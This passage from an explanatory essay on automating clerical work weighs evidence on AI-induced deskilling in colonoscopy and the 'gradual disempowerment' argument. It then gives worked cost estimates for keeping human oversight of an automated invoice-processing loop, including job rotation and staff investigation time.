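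The share of unassisted procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the number of advanced adenomas they found didn't change significantly. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of it. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

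Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
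| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear sign that they had learned anything lasting from it. Some of them did few procedures in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors work unaided again. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unassisted procedures, though it covered a single centre and some of its researchers had helped develop the AI. *Augmentation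 or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

Even a real loss of skill must be weighed against the tool's benefit. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the share of procedures that found an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. If a hospital gained those 8 points whenever it used AI and lost 6 points whenever it didn't, it would find adenomas in more procedures overall as long as it used AI in more than about 43% of them. The figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough illustration. For an office, the equivalent question is how often people will have to work without the loop or overrule it.

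The risk of losing skill may be greater in office work than in colonoscopy. A doctor using AI still performs the whole examination, but a clerk gets no practice on cases that go to an unattended loop.

### Do institutions serve people because they need workers?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar concern to whole societies. They argue that people influence governments and economies partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because those institutions can't function without them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Officials can apply a harsh law gently, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

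Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does most of this work, institutions lose those reasons to serve people, and voters and strikers lose leverage. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back from automating. Those that gain from automation can then use their wealth to weaken the rules that protect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in people permanently losing control of their future, without any AI system seizing power. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

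One reply is that earlier automation also removed many jobs, yet governments and companies still needed people for other work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could eventually do nearly all mental work, leaving people far fewer jobs to move to. They note that workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would be a sign that their argument had begun to apply.

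Another reply is that laws and votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work but often have considerable political influence, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Both examples support this claim less than they might seem to, because pensioners vote in countries that still depend on workers, and Norway's institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. Still, they suggest that it matters whether a society secures people's rights before it stops needing their work.

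*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence. A major failure or a political backlash could interrupt this process, although AI progress through 2026 has been very fast.

The argument has little bearing on whether one company should automate its invoices. It is a stronger reason for caution about tax collection, policing and benefits, where the power to refuse matters most. It also concerns the combined effect of many decisions, each of which could be reasonable by itself.

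### When the tradeoff is real

How much oversight a company loses by automating a job depends on which problems only the worker would have caught. Suppose a company handles 120,000 invoices a year, and automating the work would save it $100,000 a year after software costs. Each year, 12 of the invoices contain a fraud or error that passes every formal check and costs $20,000 on average.

| Whom the loop replaces | Faults that now get through each year | Added loss |
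|---|---|---|
| Clerks who approve nearly everything and stop 5% of the faults | 0.6 | $12,000 |
| Clerks who stop half, when auditors would stop five of those six anyway | 1 | $20,000 |
| Clerks who stop half, with nobody else looking | 6 | $120,000 |

The company loses very little by removing approvals that were given without real review. In the last row, however, it loses more than it saves by using the loop, even if the loop matches every invoice correctly.

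Few companies know which row they are in, because clerks often fix a problem with a phone call and never record it. Before automating, a company could ask its clerks to spend several months logging every case they query without a rule telling them to. If the log is almost empty, the company probably has little informal oversight to lose. A full log shows which new rules to write and roughly what the company would lose by relying on those rules alone.

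### Keeping some of both

At three minutes per invoice, the same company's clerks spend 6,000 hours a year on this work, about three full-time jobs. The company could use some of the time automation frees to preserve what the clerks contributed. The hours below are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Staff hours a year | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People process 5% of invoices without seeing the loop's answer | 300 | Skill, and a measure of common errors | Includes only about one rare fault in 20 |
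| People process every invoice on two days a year | 48 | The ability to take over | Too brief to maintain skill by itself |
| A colleague runs the loop for two weeks a year | 40 for training and handover | A fresh look at records and permissions | Needs a second trained person |
| Two trainees practise on 200 old invoices each | 67 | A supply of future checkers | Omits unknown kinds of fraud |
| Staff investigate anything that looks odd | 600 | Noticing and discretion | Easy to cut, because success is hard to see |

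The five measures together take about 1,055 hours, or 18% of the time the loop frees. At $25 an hour, they cost about $26,000, roughly a quarter of the yearly saving. If the clerks were the only independent observers, the investigations would need to stop only two of the six extra faults to cover that cost.

Some evidence supports rotation. In ACFE's cases, organisations that rotated jobs or required staff to take holidays had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that did neither. They also typically detected the fraud after 8 months rather than 12. Organisations with one good control often have others, so rotation probably explains only part of the difference. ACFE also lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign of fraud. For an automated loop, organisations should rotate whoever can change its settings, and the substitute should get records directly from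 banks and suppliers, as Swanson did.

Small companies will find this harder. Only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees in ACFE's cases had rotation or compulsory holidays, compared with 32% of larger ones. A company with one bookkeeper could ask an outside accountant to take over for a week.

People outside the company can also notice some of the problems that clerks would have caught. Customers supplied 21% of the tips in ACFE's cases and suppliers 11%. They will still see wrong bills and strange payment requests after the clerks' work is automated, but the company needs someone to read their complaints and act on them.

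The investigation time is the most valuable and the easiest to waste. If staff spend those 600 hours clicking through invoices that are nearly all correct, they will miss most of the rare faults, and the company will have replaced one kind of drudgery with another. The work is more likely to succeed, and to be better than the job it replaced, if investigators can choose what to pursue, call a supplier or visit a warehouse, and later find out whether they were right.
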